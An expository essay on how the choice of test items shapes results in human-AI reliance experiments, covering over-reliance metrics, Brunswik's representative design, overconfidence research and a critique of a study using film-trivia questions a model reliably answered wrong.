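# Item Selection in Human-AI Reliance Experiments

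## What reliance experiments measure and how their items are chosen

In a reliance experiment, people judge a series of cases with advice from an AI system, and researchers record whether they follow it. The cases might be hotel reviews that could be fake, patients with a list of symptoms, or science questions from a school exam. Researchers mostly want to know whether people can tell the system's correct advice from its wrong advice. Accepting wrong advice is called over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is called under-reliance.

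An item is a question or case, together with any AI advice on it. The choice of items determines how often the AI is wrong in the experiment, and about what. AI accuracy is the share of items in a stated set on which the advice is correct, and the AI error rate is the remaining share. People who accepted most of an AI's wrong answers in one experiment might not have accepted other wrong answers, or might have behaved differently if the AI had erred less often. The practical value of this research therefore depends on which conclusions hold for different items.

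### A typical trial

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, asked participants how many basic units of information in DNA encode one amino acid, with three and four as the options. Participants chose an answer and stated their confidence before seeing the AI's answer (three) and its confidence (85%). They could then keep or change their answer. After learning that three was correct, they rated the AI's trustworthiness out of ten and moved on to the next of thirty items. Srinivasan and Thomason included the feedback and rating to study how trust changes over time, but the rest of the procedure is standard for reliance experiments.

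The answer-first order, in which people answer before seeing the advice, comes from older research on human advice, where a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and then decides (*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, 2025). The alternative, the advice-first order, shows the case and the advice together and takes a single answer. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) uses the advice-first order because many real decisions include no independent human answer and because people who have committed to an answer may stick to it. Most experiments still ask for an answer first. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance; 20 took an answer before the advice and four showed the advice at once (a few did both).

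### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

The AI's advice is either right or wrong, and the person's final answer either accepts or rejects it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) sort their results by these two distinctions in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*.

| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
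| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong-advice items on which people accept the advice, so it uses only the bottom row. The under-reliance rate is the share of right-advice items on which people reject the advice, and it uses only the top row. Write *a* for AI accuracy, *o* for the over-reliance rate and *u* for the under-reliance rate. Two further measures pool the rows:

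Overall agreement = *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)*o*

Final accuracy = *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*)

The formula for final accuracy holds for questions with two options. With more options, someone can reject a wrong answer and pick a different wrong answer, so the formula gives an upper limit. The net effect of AI access is final accuracy minus unaided accuracy, which is the share of the same items that people get right without AI advice. The formulas for agreement and final accuracy both contain *a*, so an experimenter who changes the AI's accuracy changes both, and usually the net effect too, even if people treat right and wrong advice exactly as before.

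Pooled measures also hide which advice people accepted. Schoeffer and colleagues give an example with ten items, in which the AI is right on seven and a person accepts its advice on seven. If the person accepts all seven right answers, final accuracy is 100%. If the person accepts all three wrong answers and only four of the right ones, final accuracy is 40%. Agreement is 70% in both cases. The same paper suggests a looser definition of over-reliance as overall agreement above the AI's accuracy. By that definition, the person does not over-rely in either case, even though in the second they accept every wrong answer.

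*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why the two rows need separate treatment. In its experiment, adding explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance, pooled over right and wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference well within chance. The pooled gain is therefore not evidence that explanations helped participants catch errors.

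### Counting only disagreements

Suppose a participant thinks a hotel review is genuine, and the AI then wrongly labels it genuine. If the participant's final answer is still "genuine", there is no way to tell whether they relied on the AI, since they might well have given the same answer alone.

For this reason Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, drop every item on which the first answer and the advice agree. They also see an ethical difference between a person whom the AI talked into a mistake and a person who would have made it anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) follows the same rule. The remaining items support two ratios:

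- Relative AI reliance takes the items on which the person was first wrong and the AI was right. It is the share of these on which the person switches to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance takes the items on which the person was first right and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these on which the person stays with the right answer.

Both measures range from 0 to 1, where 1 is ideal. Calculating them requires a participant's first answer, which is largely why the answer-first order is popular.

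The choice of denominator matters a good deal. For example, a hypothetical participant answers twenty two-option items and receives correct advice on ten and wrong advice on the other ten.

| Advice | First answer | Items | Final answer accepts advice | Final answer rejects advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong, same as the AI | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right, different from the AI | 6 | 2 | 4 |
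| Right | Right, same as the AI | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong, different from the AI | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The participant accepts the advice on six of the ten wrong-advice items, an over-reliance rate of 60%. On the six wrong-advice items where the participant initially disagreed with the advice, they accept it twice, so the over-reliance rate is 33% and relative self-reliance is 67%. The under-reliance rate rises from 10% over all right-advice items to 25% over those with an initial disagreement, where relative AI reliance is 75%. Over-reliance therefore appears six times as common as under-reliance when all items are counted, but nearly equally common when only initial disagreements are counted.

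There is even a third figure. In the appendix to their review, Raees and Papangelis divide the switches from right to wrong by all initial disagreements, including those on which the AI was right. That gives two out of ten, or 20%. This version has an awkward property: double the number of right-advice items, with the participant behaving as before, and it falls to 14%, though nothing has changed in how the participant treats wrong advice. (The appendix also misprints relative self-reliance, with the same expression above and below the line, so that it always equals one. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the correct formula.)

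The gap can be smaller in real data than in an invented table. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, had 52 people diagnose 40 X-rays of imaginary creatures, first alone and then with AI advice, and told some of them that the disease was life-threatening and a larger bonus was at risk. This high-stakes group over-relied significantly more when over-reliance was counted over all wrong advice. Its median relative self-reliance was 0.33, against 0.42 in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.054). The effect size was the same on both measures, so the choice of definition changed only whether the difference was statistically significant.

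Dropping cases where the person and the AI agree can also hide harm, because an AI that confirms a person's mistake may stop them from looking again. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, offers some evidence of this. Teams missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a correct AI answer overall, but 64.5% when one AI had confirmed their own wrong answer.

The ratios can also depend on very few items. Participants in the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues saw eight reviews with wrong advice and got about 55% of all reviews right on their own. If they did equally well on reviews with right and wrong advice, each person's relative self-reliance depended on four or five reviews, which differed from person to person. A harder set of reviews would have left fewer. Counting disagreements isolates the influence of the advice, but the result still depends on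 which items are chosen.

### Three ways of choosing items

Adversarial items are those that researchers choose or build because the AI gets them wrong. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, which their chosen model almost always got wrong.

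Experimenters who preset accuracy decide what share of the AI's advice is correct. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave a chatbot hidden prompts that made it accurate on some reasoning problems and faulty on others.

Researchers build a natural sample by drawing items by a known rule from the cases that arise in real use and keeping the AI's own advice on them. For instance, a hospital could take every fiftieth scan from last year's records, along with what its software reported at the time.

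A natural sample has a built-in link to a target population, the defined set of real cases to which the researchers want to apply the result. Adversarial items and preset accuracy have no such link. The psychologist Egon Brunswik criticised laboratory experiments in general for lacking it.

### Cases, source of advice and error rate

An experimenter decides separately which cases to show, whether the advice comes from a real model, and how often the advice is wrong. People often treat these decisions as one property when they call a study "realistic" or "artificial."

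| Study | Cases | Source of the advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 1a | Obscure film details | Live language model | Nearly all |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, Study 1b | Obscure film details | Stored wrong answers | All |
| Schemmer and colleagues | Hotel reviews from a research dataset | Trained model | 50% |
| Johnson | Computer-generated X-rays | Trained model | 30% |
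| Srinivasan and Thomason, science questions | Hand-picked exam questions | Simulated | 29% or 36% |

The hotel-review study is the easiest to misread. It used a real model that was 86% accurate, but half of the advice participants saw was wrong because the researchers picked equal numbers of reviews from each combination of true label and predicted label. The model had really made every one of these mistakes, but the researchers' selection determined how often participants saw them.

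Johnson's model scored 90% on X-rays like those it had trained on and 69% on a set with more varied body positions. The experiment used 28 right and 12 wrong recommendations, so 70% were right, which is close to the model's score on the more varied set. However, that set does not represent any real population of patients.

Simulating advice changes which items the AI gets wrong, as well as how many. Srinivasan and Thomason drew a probability for each item and determined at random whether the AI would answer correctly, regardless of the question. Their AI was therefore as likely to miss an easy question as a hard one. A real model's errors may cluster on particular kinds of items, perhaps ones that people also find hard, or ones where any attentive person would catch the error. Two experiments with the same AI accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how easy the AI's errors are to spot.

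The review by Raees and Papangelis gives a fair but limited picture of current practice. They narrowed 729 search results to 22 studies, keeping only those that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour, so their counts describe a careful subset of the field. Sixteen of the studies reported final accuracy, 13 an over-reliance measure, eight an under-reliance measure, ten relative AI reliance and nine relative self-reliance. Fifteen used a real model and seven simulated one. Twenty used lay participants or crowd workers.

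Their main coding categories include the task domain, the participants' expertise and whether the AI was real, but not how the researchers selected the cases or how often the advice was wrong. Thirteen studies that measure over-reliance may therefore cover quite different sets of errors. Over-reliance can vary widely even within one study. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, AI advice misled teams that had started out correct 1.7% of the time, but more than 10% of the time when the AIs agreed on the same wrong answer.

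## The argument for sampling test items from real situations

Psychologists argued about how to choose test items decades before the first reliance experiments. From the early 1940s, Egon Brunswik held that most laboratory experiments could not show how well people judge, because the experimenters had made up the situations. He proposed representative design, in which researchers sample situations from the target population, much as pollsters sample voters, so that the sample keeps the population's statistical properties. Most of his colleagues rejected the idea. The best evidence for it came long after his death, from research on overconfidence. Overconfidence researchers study whether people trust their own answers too much, much as over-reliance researchers study whether people trust an AI's answers too much. In both fields, the experimenter usually picks the questions.

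### Cue validity

People often have to judge things they cannot observe. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, give the example of a judge who must predict whether a defendant will abscond on bail. The judge sees only cues, such as the defendant's age, the charge and whether they have a permanent address. Each cue predicts absconding imperfectly. For example, some defendants without a permanent address still turn up for trial.

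Cue validity measures how well a cue predicts the outcome in a stated population. Brunswik measured it as a correlation, but Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, use a proportion. Their participants had to say which of two West German cities had more inhabitants, and one useful cue was whether a city had a football team in the top national league. Among all pairs of cities with more than 100,000 people where only one has such a team, the city with the team is larger in 91% of pairs, so the cue's validity is 0.91. This figure would be different for a different set of cities.

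Brunswik built on this idea by arguing that people learn from experience which cues to trust and how far, so their habits suit the surroundings in which they learned them. An experimenter who chooses items by hand can easily change how often the cues are right. Suppose someone has learned that the football cue is right about nine times in ten, and a researcher gives them pairs of cities chosen for their surprising answers, in which the cue is right only half the time. They will be about 90% confident but only 50% correct, so they will look badly overconfident even though their belief about German cities is true.

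Gigerenzer and colleagues compare this to a wine taster whose friend brings bottles from his cellar and asks where the grapes grew. The taster knows the relevant cues and can usually name a region with some confidence. But the friend sometimes picks an untypical bottle to test the taster's limits, so the score understates how well the taster would do with ordinary wine. Such a test is fine as long as nobody treats the score as the taster's usual accuracy.

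### Systematic design and the double standard

Brunswik criticised systematic design, the standard method of experimental psychology then and now. The experimenter varies one or a few factors, holds everything else constant and looks for a change in behaviour. This is a good way to find out whether one thing causes another, but Brunswik objected that it also changes which cues occur together.

In experiments on size perception, for example, observers judged objects at a fixed distance. A larger object therefore always cast a larger image on the eye, and the experimenter could not tell whether observers were responding to the size of the object or the size of the image. A factorial design, which combines every level of one factor with every level of another, separates the two, but it also makes all combinations equally common, including some that rarely occur outside the laboratory. Cues that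 normally go together no longer do, so people can no longer rely on one cue when another is missing. Brunswik thought this ability to substitute cues was central to good judgment.

Brunswik also accused psychologists of a double standard. They took care to test enough people to support general claims, but gave little thought to whether they had tested enough situations. *Representative Design* (Hammond, 1998) illustrates this with studies of how accurately people judge the character of others. Researchers would recruit between 50 and several hundred judges, have them all assess the same person, and then report a finding about judging people in general. Hammond, a student of Brunswik's, argues that researchers may generalise only to the circumstances or objects they have sampled.

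Dhami and colleagues found the same imbalance in psychologists' training. Of the 43 research methods textbooks they checked, almost all stressed representative sampling of participants, but only seven mentioned sampling of materials and only one explained representative design. Researchers who study AI reliance have inherited this habit. Even the review by Raees and Papangelis codes the participants' expertise but not how the cases were chosen.

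Hogarth (2005), in *The challenge of representative design in psychology and economics*, classifies experiments by whether their participants are representative and whether their situations are. He considers situations harder to make representative. Researchers who have recruited the wrong people can recruit others with the right profile, but they seldom have a list of situations to sample from.

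Brunswik used "ecological validity" to mean the validity of a cue in the world. Researchers now mostly use the term to mean that an experiment resembles real life, which Hammond regards as a corruption of the term. A reliance experiment can have realistic screens, real doctors and a real model, and still present a mix of cases that no doctor would meet.

### One student, 180 situations

Brunswik tried out his method in a study published in 1944. For four weeks an experimenter periodically followed a student through her ordinary days at Berkeley, indoors and out. At random intervals the experimenter asked her to stop and estimate the size and distance of whatever object was most conspicuous to her at that moment. The experimenter made an estimate too, for comparison, and then measured the object. They did this in 180 situations.

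The student's daily life supplied the objects, rather than the experimenter, so the things she saw often were tested often, at the distances and in the surroundings in which she normally saw them. As Hogarth points out, the study supports conclusions about her ability to judge sizes and distances even though she was the only participant. It does not support conclusions about other people. Brunswik had reversed the usual imbalance by sampling many situations and only one person. He conceded that he had not precisely defined the population of situations he was sampling.

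Following people around is expensive, but phones have made it cheaper. Hogarth messaged 34 students and business executives up to four times a day for up to two weeks and asked about the decision they were making and the feedback they expected on it. He collected about 1,200 decisions this way, none of which he had selected himself.

### Evidence from overconfidence and hindsight

In a typical overconfidence experiment, people choose between two answers to a general-knowledge question and state their confidence, from 50% (a guess) to 100% (certain). Overconfidence is mean confidence minus the percentage of correct answers. Psychologists had repeatedly found that people were overconfident. When people said they were certain, for instance, they were right only about 80% of the time.

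Gigerenzer and colleagues suspected that the overconfidence found in earlier studies came from how the questions were selected. They drew 25 cities at random from the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked 80 students at the University of Konstanz which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. The same students answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. The students were overconfident on the general-knowledge questions and almost perfectly calibrated on the city questions.

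Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, then looked for the same pattern across the literature. They counted a set of questions as representative only if its authors reported defining a population and drawing from it at random. They found 35 representative sets and 95 selected ones.

| Questions | Mean confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (points) |
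|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 experiment, selected questions | 66.7% | 52.9% | 13.8 |
| 1991 experiment, random city pairs | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 |
| 2000 review, 95 selected sets | 73% | 64% | 9 |
| 2000 review, 35 representative sets | 73% | 72% | 1 |

In both comparisons, selection changed accuracy far more than confidence. In the 1991 experiment, accuracy differed by 19 points between the two sets and confidence by four. In the review, confidence did not differ at all. Brunswik's argument predicts this pattern, because confidence reflects what people have learned about the world, while accuracy depends on the questions in front of them. The 1991 experiment alone would be weak evidence, because its two sets differed in subject as well as in how the researchers had chosen them. The review covers many more subjects. Some of its "selected" sets may have been close to random, but such mislabelling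 would probably work against its conclusion.

The students in the 1991 experiment also estimated, after every 50 questions, how many they had answered correctly. Their estimates were off by only about one on the selected questions, but were about nine too low on the random city pairs. According to Gigerenzer and colleagues, the students judged each answer by what they knew about cities, but estimated their total score from their experience of tests, where they had learned to expect trick questions. Participants in an AI experiment may likewise suspect that the researchers have planted errors, and be warier of the advice than they would be at work.

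Item selection also affects hindsight bias, people's tendency to believe after the fact that they would have known the answer. *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design?*, by Hoffrage and Hertwig, describes a 1997 study in which Winman told people the answer to a question, such as whether Egypt or Bulgaria has the higher life expectancy, and then asked which country they would have picked. With selected questions, 42% of items produced hindsight bias, compared with 29% when he drew the countries at random. Fourteen of 20 participants scored better in hindsight than in foresight on the selected set, compared with three of 20 on the random set.

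Outside these two topics the evidence is mixed. Dhami and colleagues found nine studies that compared how people weigh cues in representative and unrepresentative cases, and six of the nine reported differences. In one of those six, livestock experts seemed to use nine to eleven cues when they rated pigs described on paper, but fewer than three when they rated pigs in photographs. With only eight photographs, however, a statistical analysis could hardly have detected many cues. Visual perception experiments that compared selected and representative materials found little or no difference. How much sampling matters therefore depends on the task, and an effect found with trivia questions may not be the same size with AI advice.

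### Were the selected questions just harder?

Griffin and Tversky objected in 1992 that the overconfidence result might simply reflect the difficulty of the questions. Overconfidence generally grows as questions get harder, a pattern known as the hard-easy effect, and the selected questions in the 1991 experiment were much harder than the city pairs. Griffin and Tversky had also found overconfidence on hard questions about American states.

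Juslin and colleagues answered by comparing sets of equal difficulty. They matched the 12 representative sets on which people got fewer than 70% right with 29 selected sets, so that both groups averaged 65% correct. Overconfidence was 10 points in the selected sets and five in the representative ones. Difficulty therefore does not explain the whole gap, but some overconfidence remained even with random sampling. Selection seems to have roughly doubled overconfidence on hard questions. However, the studies differed in many other ways, and Juslin and colleagues advise caution about cause and effect.

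They also argued that the hard-easy effect is largely a statistical artefact. Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so accuracy appears on both sides of the comparison. If people do badly on a test by chance, the test looks harder and they look more overconfident. The confidence scale also runs only from 50% to 100%, so people who are guessing can only err upwards and people who are certain can only err downwards. In 17 representative data sets from their own laboratory, overconfidence rose by about six points for every ten-point fall in accuracy. After they corrected for both problems, it rose by two points, which they could not distinguish from zero.

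Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, later put the first of these points into general form. Write *d* for the share correct on a test and *f* for mean confidence, so that overconfidence is *f* − *d*. Across a series of tests,

cov(*d*, *f* − *d*) = cov(*d*, *f*) − var(*d*)

A negative value is a hard-easy effect, and the value is always negative if confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does. Merkle shows that this holds in almost all realistic experiments. Even people whose confidence on every question equals their chance of being right will show the effect, because luck changes their score on a short test but not their confidence. The hard-easy effect therefore cannot support either Griffin and Tversky's account of how people judge or a rival account. The comparison at equal difficulty remains the better evidence.

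The outcome of this dispute matters little to readers of reliance experiments. Researchers who pick test items often make them harder, more misleading or both. In any of these cases, the score measures how people did on those items, and they would have done better on items drawn at random from real situations.

### Random samples from the wrong population

Researchers who draw items at random must still choose which population to draw them from. Hoffrage and Hertwig report a study in which Austrian students judged which of two American cities was larger. Ten students saw random pairs of cities with more than 200,000 inhabitants, and another ten saw random pairs of cities with more than 400,000.

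The first group was 70.7% confident and 72.3% correct, so it showed no overconfidence. The second was 73.6% confident and 61.5% correct, an overconfidence of 12.1 points. Ten people is a small group, but the results were similar in four further groups, for which the experimenters controlled how often the students had heard of just one of the two cities. Overconfidence in these groups was close to zero with the wider range of cities and nine to ten points with the narrower one.

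The students mostly chose the city they had heard of, or knew more about. When they recognised only one city in a pair, it was the larger one in 77% of pairs from the wider range, but in only 69% of pairs of big cities. The students did not notice that this cue was less valid for big cities. They were more confident about those cities, presumably because they recognised more of them.

A critic could say that this makes representative design meaningless, since a researcher can produce or remove overconfidence by moving a threshold. Hoffrage and Hertwig admit they have no general answer. Any sample that represents one population misrepresents some larger or smaller one. They suggest choosing a small, complete population, such as all African countries, or finding out which cases people encounter. For example, big cities come up in conversation and newspapers far more often than small ones, so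 a list that counts every city once may not match anyone's experience.

Their result also shows that Brunswik's argument contains two separate claims. The first, about sampling, is that a random sample from a population shows how well people do on that population. The second, about learning, is that people do well on populations they know. The students' 12 points of overconfidence contradict the second claim, at least for big American cities, but not the first. Austrian students are overconfident when they judge pairs of big American cities, and a representative sample should show that, so a poor result is not evidence that the sample was wrong.

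### AI advice as a cue

An AI's answer is a cue whose validity is the AI's accuracy on the target population. People who use a system for months can learn roughly how often it is right and adjust how readily they accept its advice. This habit may look foolish in an experiment even if it is sensible where they work.

In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, someone who always accepted the model's advice would score 50%, below the 55% or so that participants scored alone. On the model's ordinary output, the same person would score 86%.

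This problem affects the over-reliance rate too, even though the rate counts only items with wrong advice, because users also learn when a system tends to be wrong. For example, a hypothetical AI is right on 90 of every 100 real cases. It marks 20 of the 100 as uncertain, and those 20 include eight of its ten errors. An experienced user accepts all unmarked advice and checks all marked advice. For simplicity, the example assumes that checking catches every error. The table shows how this user would do with three sets of errors.

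| Wrong-advice items in the test | Share of errors marked uncertain | Over-reliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the AI's real errors | 80% | 20% |
| Simulated errors, placed without regard to the marks | 20% | 80% |
| Errors chosen because the AI was confident | 0% | 100% |

The user behaves the same way in all three tests, and the AI's accuracy could be 90% in each. The tests differ in how the warning sign relates to the AI's errors. Other signs, such as a blurred scan or a question on a subject the model handles badly, work the same way. A test meant to show how people rely on an AI at work therefore has to preserve how many cases the AI gets wrong, which cases they are, and what they look like.

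Pooling more experiments does not solve this problem. *Sampling complex social and behavioral phenomena* (2024) uses the example of overconfidence to warn researchers who want to map a phenomenon by surveying past studies that those studies are often a biased sample of it. An average over-reliance rate across published experiments would likewise depend on the items that researchers chose. The commentary responds to a proposal for "integrative" experiments, which sample from a map of the many ways an experiment could vary. Another response, *Representative design* (Holleman, Dhami and colleagues, 2024), argues that this approach cannot guarantee that results hold outside the laboratory, and that Brunswik's method addresses the problem directly.

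### Where the argument is strong and where it is weaker

Brunswik's argument is strongest for quantitative claims about real practice, such as how often radiologists accept a tool's mistakes or whether lawyers do better with a chatbot than without it. These are claims about a population of cases, and a researcher who has not sampled that population has no statistical basis for them. This is true whether the users have learned the AI's accuracy well, badly or not at all.

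Hammond describes two standard objections to sampling situations. The first is that it can't be done, or not easily. He thought this objection would weaken as recordings made it possible to replay real working conditions, such as a weather forecaster's radar images. AI tools that store each case with the advice they gave should make sampling easier still.

The other objection is that many experimenters want to test a hypothesis, not to generalise, so they choose whatever conditions test it best. Hammond saw an impasse here, but I think the experimenters have a good point when the question is about a mechanism. Hoffrage and Hertwig give an example, a computer simulation of two rules for guessing which of two German cities is larger. The first rule picks a city you recognise over one you do not, and otherwise guesses. The second does the same, except that when you recognise both cities it picks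 the one whose name comes to mind faster. Across the 83 largest cities, the rules differ in accuracy by only about one percentage point and usually give the same answer. Among the ten largest, the second rule gets 70% right and the first 62%. A researcher who wants to know which rule people use should therefore test the ten largest cities, even though they are unrepresentative.

The same goes for a researcher who asks whether people accept wrong advice more readily when it comes with an explanation. Randomly assigning explanations gives a sound answer for the items in the test, and including many items with wrong advice makes that answer more precise. But the size of the effect may not carry over to real situations because, as Hogarth notes, factors that the experimenter held constant vary in the world, and they vary together. Even the direction could change if explanations help with some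 kinds of error and hurt with others.

Random sampling can easily miss rare but grave failures. Suppose an AI makes a dangerous mistake in one case in 1,000. A random sample of 200 cases has about an 82% chance of containing no such mistake, so researchers will probably learn nothing from it about how people respond to one. Researchers who want to study these failures have to find or construct them, as they do in experiments with adversarial items. Users rarely encounter such failures either. Hogarth cites research showing that people who learn about risks from experience do not give small probabilities the extra weight that people often give them when reading a description. People may therefore learn a system's ordinary accuracy over years of use but remain unprepared for its worst errors.

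The learning claim is weakest for new tools. Gigerenzer and colleagues assume that people have had repeated experience of the cues, and Dhami and colleagues note that novices have no settled way of judging for researchers to measure. Most participants in reliance experiments meet the AI for the first time in the experiment, so they have no well-founded expectation that an unusual error rate could violate. If they get feedback after every item, as in the experiment by Srinivasan and Thomason, they learn the accuracy that the experimenter chose. A random sample of real cases would still show how newcomers handle those cases, but not how they will handle them after six months or after an update has changed what the system gets wrong.

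## Experiments whose questions are chosen to make the AI wrong

In July 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues used adversarial items in five experiments with 3,132 participants to test whether people still say "I don't know" when an AI offers an answer. Participants almost stopped saying it, even though the AI's answers were nearly always wrong. It is harder to tell whether they acted unreasonably.

### Six questions about films

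All participants got the same six questions:

- What animal is on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix*?
- What is Agatha's signature hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*?
- What colour is the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*?
- What vehicle does Monica drive in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, an Italian comedy?
- What colour is the turtle in the animated film *Momo*?
- What pet does Asenath have in *Joseph: King of Dreams*?

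The researchers reasoned that people rarely write about such details online, so a language model trained mostly on online text would tend to make something up. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, did so almost every time. Participants never saw its name.

Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers counted "I don't know", a blank response or random typing as suspending judgment, but counted a hesitant guess such as "green?" as an answer.

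In Study 1a, a randomly chosen group could send each question to the live model before answering. The model failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so for Study 1b the researchers stored three of its wrong answers to each question and showed one at random to anyone who asked. The later studies used the same 18 stored answers.

Studies 2 to 4 added payment for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for suspending judgment. Study 2 also asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 100 after each question. Study 3 dropped the ratings because they might have encouraged guessing, and reminded paid participants of the payment rule at every question. In Study 4, the advice appeared beside each question without participants asking for it, much as AI summaries now appear in search results.

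| Study | Advice | Paid for accuracy | Suspended judgment, without AI → with AI | Correct, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Live, on request | No | 36% → 6% | Not measured |
| 1b | Stored, on request | No | 44% → 3% | Not measured |
| 2 | Stored, on request | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| 2 | Stored, on request | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| 3 | Stored, on request | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
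| 3 | Stored, on request | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| 4 | Stored, automatic | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| 4 | Stored, automatic | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

The drop in suspended judgment is large in every row. It was about as large when the advice appeared automatically, so it does not depend on people choosing to ask.

Participants with AI were more confident but less accurate than those without it. Among unpaid participants in Study 2, people without AI had a mean confidence of 29.6 and got 27.6% of the questions right, which is close to perfect calibration. People with AI had a mean confidence of 75.9 and got 10.0% right.

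Payment made people somewhat warier. Paid participants asked for advice on 4.93 of the six questions in Study 2, compared with 5.44 for unpaid participants, and on 4.53 compared with 5.27 in Study 3. They also got more answers right than unpaid participants when the AI was available. The researchers had predicted that payment would encourage people to suspend judgment, but less so when they had AI advice. None of the three studies supported this. In Study 3, the clearest case, payment raised the rate of suspended judgment by nine percentage points without AI and six with it. Paid participants still lost money by following bad advice. Based on the Study 3 figures, the average loss over the six questions was about 3 cents without AI and about 36 cents with it.

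### What counted as a right answer

The researchers did not measure how often participants' final answers matched the advice, so the studies do not give an over-reliance rate, but the answer key allows a rough estimate. According to the key, one of the 18 stored answers is correct (the turtle is green) and another is partly correct (the team wears white with dark blue trim). Someone who copied every answer would score 6% to 11% on average. Unpaid participants with AI scored 7% to 11%, so most of them probably copied most of the time.

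The answer key also accepts some very easy guesses. "A car" earns a point for Monica's vehicle, a blue Toyota Aygo, and "a cat" earns one for Asenath's pet. Someone who would have written "a car" could lose the point by copying the AI's more specific "Fiat 500". Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from people replacing a vague but correct guess with a specific wrong one. The published averages pool all six questions, so they do not show how much.

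Finally, the questions are adversarial for one model. Marcoccia and colleagues also put them to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three got the question about Monica's vehicle wrong. By the study's key, GPT-5.5 and Gemini got the other five right, and Claude got three of the six. Someone who copied GPT-5.5's answers would have scored 83%, about three times the unaided accuracy. The researchers say they wanted to isolate what happens when an unreliable answer is available, not to estimate how accurate AI assistants are.

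### Was it sensible to follow the advice?

When an AI is usually right, people who stop saying "I don't know" and follow its advice may be sensibly relying on a better-informed source. To rule this out, Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the AI would get wrong. They argue that following advice that is nearly always wrong cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool.

The problem with this argument is that the participants did not know the advice was wrong. They did not know which model they were using, and the paper does not describe them ever learning how accurate it was or whether an answer was right. They had to rely on their experience with AI outside the study. Anyone used to a leading chatbot in mid-2026 had good reason to expect mostly correct answers, and GPT-5.5 would have answered most of these same questions correctly.

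*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes two definitions of appropriate reliance. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the person accepts advice that turns out to be right and rejects advice that turns out to be wrong. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if the person accepts advice whenever they could expect the AI to do better than they would. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the AI on the one occasion when it errs, their reliance is inappropriate under the outcome-graded definition, though nobody would advise them to act differently next time. Fok and Weld also imagine two identical loan applications on which the AI gives the same advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so under the outcome-graded definition the loan officer should accept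 the advice in one case and reject it in the other, with no way to tell the two cases apart.

The over-reliance rate grades by outcome, so a high rate does not by itself show poor judgment.

The payment rule in Studies 2 to 4 makes it possible to work out what a participant should have done. Let *p* be the chance, as far as the participant can tell, that an answer is right. The expected gain from giving it, in cents, is

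10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

This is positive only if *p* is above 0.5. A paid participant should therefore choose whichever answer seems more likely to be right, their own or the AI's, and give it only if they think it is probably right. An unpaid participant loses nothing by guessing, so they have no financial reason to say "I don't know".

The confidence ratings suggest that people acted in line with their beliefs. Paid participants in Study 2 had a mean confidence of 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it. If these ratings are read as probabilities, people with AI were right to answer, given what they believed, and their mistake was to believe the AI. The pattern resembles the results of the overconfidence experiments with misleading trivia questions, where accuracy fell and confidence barely changed. However, participants rated their confidence after answering, so high confidence may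 be a result of accepting a fluent answer rather than the reason for accepting it.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, explain why the source of a mistake matters. A person may misjudge how often the AI is right, or may know how often it is right but fail to use that knowledge in the case at hand. Telling people the AI's accuracy might fix the first problem. The second may require better incentives or a procedure that makes people think before they accept the AI's answer. An experiment that records only wrong final answers cannot separate the two problems.

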